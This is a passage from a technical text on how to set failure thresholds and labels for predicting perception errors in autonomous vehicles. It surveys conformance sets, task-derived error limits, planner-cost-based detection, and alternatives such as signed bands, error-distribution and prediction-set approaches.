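Correctness depends on the vehicle and its controller, so engineers can check it by calculation. Conformance depends on a neural network and the weather, and they can only test it on data. Each violation of conformance is a failure in the sense that matters for the proof, which gives the label

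z = 1 if f(x) is not in M(y), and 0 otherwise.

In the braking example, M(y) contains every possible estimate while the obstacle is more than 18.75 m away. At 18.75 m, it contains only estimates up to 20.75 m. The threshold is no longer a single number, because it depends on the state and the direction of the error.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, computed such sets for a simulated car that keeps to its lane with the help of a camera. The base model estimates the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its heading. The method works as follows:

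1. It divides the possible states of the car into regions.
2. In each region, it fits a linear function to pairs of true and estimated values, which captures the base model's typical bias there.
3. A solver searches for the estimate closest to the value of this function that would make the car violate the safety condition.
4. The distance to that estimate, minus a small allowance for numerical error, becomes the permitted radius for the region.

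The base model's estimates stayed within the radius more than 90% of the time in some conditions and much less often in others. Hsieh and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to their safety condition, which was stricter than staying in the lane. An estimate can therefore fall outside the radius without the car leaving the lane, so labels from such a contract mark more failures than occur in the task. A radius also applies equally in all directions. In the braking example, the smallest dangerous error is an estimate 2 m too far, so a radius of 2 m would again mark an estimate 3 m too near as a failure.

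Simpler geometry can provide thresholds too. Reid (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, derived limits on the error in a car's estimate of its own position from lane widths, curves and vehicle sizes in the United States. On motorways, a passenger car's estimate may be off by at most 0.57 m to the side and 1.40 m along the road. On local streets, the limit is 0.29 m in both directions, so a 0.5 m error to the side that is acceptable on a motorway counts as a failure there. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) concludes that there is no universal threshold for critical speed and position errors, because the danger depends on the situation.

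A task can also tolerate an error for a certain time. *The missing link* (2021) examines a car that loses sight of a stopped vehicle while braking for it. At ten frames a second, the situation becomes dangerous when braking stops for five frames, and the tracker drops the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. The detector must therefore miss the vehicle at least 14 times in a row to create the danger. A label for single frames would count each miss as a failure, even if the detector found the vehicle again after three.

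### Labels tied to one planner

Thresholds derived from the task change when the planner does, like the forest drone's plan-agreement labels. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a method that selects the parts of a camera image that matter to a planner. Precision was 14 to 22 points lower when the regions selected for a braking controller on straight paths were used for a controller for curved paths, and 10 to 21 points lower when they were used for a collision warning. Failure labels made for one controller can become outdated in the same way after a software update.

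A perception error can also push the planner further toward the right decision. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives the example of a traffic cone that the car might not hit if it drives on, though braking is the right decision. If faulty perception makes the collision look certain, the planner favors braking even more strongly. A label that marked every change in the planner's calculation as a failure would include this case.

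The cost a planner assigns to a situation can help separate harmful errors from harmless ones. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer et al., 2022) applies this idea to forecasts of how other road users will move. If a car is forecast to go straight but turns into the automated vehicle's lane, the planning cost rises and the error counts as harmful. If it turns the other way, the forecast is just as wrong but harmless.

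The detector raises an alarm when the actual cost is among the highest costs the planner expected from the forecasts. For the test, a person inspected plots of 2,568 short stretches of driving and marked 3.5% as harmful errors. The detector had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.693 for a score based only on how unlikely the actual movement was under the forecast. On recordings of human driving without collisions, that score raised alarms in 58.5% of cases and the cost-based detector in about 5%.

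Even with a better quantity, the threshold still has to be chosen. Farid and colleagues first defined a failure as a cost in the top 5% of the expected range, a common convention in statistics. They set the detector to miss fewer than 5% of failures, but it missed 13.9% of the failures a person had marked. The cutoff that best matched that person's judgement was about the top 35%. A small hand-labelled set is enough to find such a mismatch, and they suggest using one to choose the cutoff.

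### Alternatives to a single cutoff

A predictor can estimate the probability that the error exceeds 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75 m at once. To keep the three estimates consistent, it can output a probability for each of the four error bands these thresholds define, then add up the probabilities of the bands above each threshold. In the invented example of worn markings and roadworks, the planner could then distinguish the scene where perception is always slightly wrong from the one where it is sometimes very wrong. The highest band contains the fewest examples, so its estimate is the least certain.

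**Signed classes.** The three bands that Rabiee and Biswas use for depth separate estimates that are too near from those that are too far. The bands need not be symmetric. In the braking example, the limit could be 2 m for estimates that are too far and perhaps 5 m for those that are too near, with the near limit depending on how much unnecessary braking passengers will accept.

A predictor can also estimate the size of the error in metres. If the reference measures a 0.95 m error as 1.05 m, the training target is then off by only 0.10 m, whereas a 1 m threshold would reverse the label. However, a predictor trained with the usual squared loss learns the average error. It would always rate worn markings (0.60 m on average) as worse than roadworks (0.45 m), even for a planner that is only affected by errors above 0.75 m.

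The predictor's target can be an effort instead of a distance. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes grading each error by the effort a planner would need to avoid a collision. In the braking table, this effort could be the required deceleration, which rises from 4.7 m/s² when the estimate is 3 m too near to 6.2 m/s² when it is 2.5 m too far. A car that can brake at 6 m/s² fails only in the last case, and a program can recompute the labels for a car with different brakes.

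**Error distribution.** Rabiee and Biswas object that most earlier predictors, including the one on the forest drone, only classify outputs as right or wrong. Some planners can use the full error distribution to limit the probability of a collision. For the dark wall, with a mean error of 1 m and a standard deviation of 0.7 m, the probability of an overestimate above 2 m is 7.7%. For a second car with a margin of 3 m, the same prediction gives a 0.2% probability of exceeding the margin, without retraining the predictor.

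These figures depend on the shape of the error distribution, which is hard to learn where it matters most. If stereo on wet glass is usually right and sometimes 10 m off, a normal distribution describes neither case well. Rabiee and Biswas suggest simplifying learning by predicting only the length of the error vector, but this loses the error's direction, and a braking car needs to know the sign.

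*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses a neural network to predict the set of true states that could have produced a given estimate. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in that set. The states must be ordered by risk so that any command that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe.

The test used 54 simulated drives behind another car, with different roads, weather and controllers. All the drives ended safely with exact positions, but 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure with estimates from two neural networks. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the predicted set. On new data, the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) used a similar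 set to land a quadcopter, which failed to land safely without it.

A prediction set needs no error threshold, but someone has to choose how often it must contain the true value. A larger set contains it more often but makes the vehicle more cautious.

A fixed error threshold gives a yes-or-no label, which is easy to explain and audit. In training, a single weight can then balance rare failures against successes. When a predictor learns error size instead, the many small errors can dominate its training, and there is no equally simple remedy. If one controller works within a narrow range of speeds, as on a warehouse robot, a fixed threshold based on its stopping distance may be enough. The stable AUROC on the lane data also suggests that a moderate mistake in choosing τ need not ruin the ranking.

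A yes-or-no label can also cover failures that have no error size, such as a missed lane or pedestrian. Delecki and colleagues counted a lost track as a failure, along with errors above 2 m. A model that predicts error size would need an invented number or a separate output for such cases.
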